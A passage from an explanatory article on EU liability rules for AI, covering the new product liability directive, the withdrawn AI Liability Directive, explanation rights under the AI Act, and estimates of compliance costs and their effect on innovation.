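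The sensor maker has then paid twice its share for a bankruptcy it didn't cause, the kind of unfairness Reed and colleagues object to. But somebody has to bear the €500,000, and the patient had even less control over the start-up's finances than the two suppliers did. They could have asked whether the start-up was insured before doing business with it.

Joint liability reaches further than a British building liability order, which can't make an unrelated model developer pay for a bankrupt start-up. But it applies to the developer only if the developer's own product was defective. If the model worked properly and the start-up's design caused the overdose, the developer owes nothing and the patient may go uncompensated. The developer and the sensor maker therefore have a strong incentive to blame the insolvent firm, which may no longer have any staff to contradict them. The directive lets member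 states set up compensation schemes for such victims, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

The firms can't limit their liability to the patient by contract, so disclaimers in an app's terms of use have no effect. Carelessness by an outsider, such as a nurse who ignored a warning, doesn't reduce the firms' liability either. A court can reduce it if the patient was careless, so a firm could still make the kind of argument OpenAI makes about Adam Raine's breach of its terms.

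The firms remain largely free to shift the cost among themselves. If the developer's contract makes the sensor maker reimburse it for any claim, the patient still gets €1 million, but the developer may pay nothing for its own defective model. Colorado voids some clauses like this, but the directive has no such rule. It does give small software suppliers some protection by holding a manufacturer to any agreement not to recover its losses from them. Linked companies count towards the supplier's size, so a large developer can't use this rule by selling its model through a tiny subsidiary.

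### Losses and firms outside the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. If these rules had applied to the earlier cases, Adam Raine's parents could have brought a claim, though they would still have had to prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused his death. Derek Mobley could not have claimed for his rejected job applications, nor Jake Moffatt for his air fare, nor the Munich publisher for the damage to its reputation.

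The new product liability rules cover companies that make and supply products, but usually not those that use them. If a hospital buys a good diagnostic system and ignores its warnings, it is not liable as a manufacturer. A patient harmed as a result has to sue the hospital under national law, which usually means proving fault.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims of this kind. The Council of the EU described it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage caused by AI. It would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presume fault if they refused. If the claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach affected what the AI system did. The proposal would have covered any loss that national law compensates,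 including discrimination and financial loss where a country allows such claims.

In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. Technology companies had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the opinion of the European Parliament's consumer protection committee, had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on it, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake, and consumer and digital rights groups also objected.

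The proposal was more modest than this dispute suggests, because claimants would still have had to prove fault in most cases. But its withdrawal left protection weakest where AI decisions are hardest for outsiders to see. EU equality law gives rejected job applicants some help, because an employer must disprove discrimination once an applicant has established facts that suggest it. Those facts are hard to find, however. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that Galina Meister, a software engineer whom a German company had turned down twice, had no right to find out whether it had hired somebody else, although a court could count the company's silence against it.

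### Explaining a decision without the records

Under the AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. This right will have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Even then, the deployer may be unable to answer. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the settings or the documents it used. The Act requires each firm to keep only the logs under its own control, so a bank whose supplier runs the software may have almost no logs.

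The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2023, under data protection law. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on its score. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask, because the lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

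This is a good answer to a supplier that blames its customer, and it could also apply to hiring scores. But it depends on how heavily the customer relied on the score, so a supplier can still claim that a human reviewer made the decision. A simpler rule would require suppliers to keep records for each decision and give them to the customer when somebody asks for an explanation.

### What the rules cost

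In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to suspend the main AI Act duties for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold European companies back. The EU later conceded that compliance was more burdensome than expected, but blamed this largely on delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities, which is as much a reason to finish the standards as to reduce the duties.

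Cost estimates for the high-risk rules are forecasts, because the duties haven't started. When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to make compliant and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, in total between 5% and 9% of its value. The research behind this estimate put the cost of a quality management system, for a firm without one, at €193,000 to €330,000. A large company could spread that cost over many products, but it might keep a start-up out of the market.

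The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, predicted in 2021 that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures replied that the think tank had applied their highest cost estimate, which was for firms with no existing controls, far too widely.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines how lawsuits affected innovation in American medical implants. After the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won almost all the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. New patents for implants fell by about a third compared with those for other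 medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected these suppliers from most such lawsuits.

An AI developer could similarly refuse to supply medical start-ups if it might have to pay for their mistakes. But DuPont earned almost nothing from implants and could easily give them up, whereas selling models to other businesses is a large part of what AI developers do. The European directive also makes a component maker liable only if its own component was defective. The cost of defending itself drove DuPont away, and courts could spare AI developers much of that cost by dismissing weak claims early.

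Liability can also encourage innovation, because a safer product attracts fewer claims. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that American manufacturers facing moderate liability costs spent more on developing products, and that spending fell only when those costs became very high. Nobody yet knows whether European AI developers will face costs high enough to reduce their spending. By 9 December 2030, the Commission must report on the new directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance.
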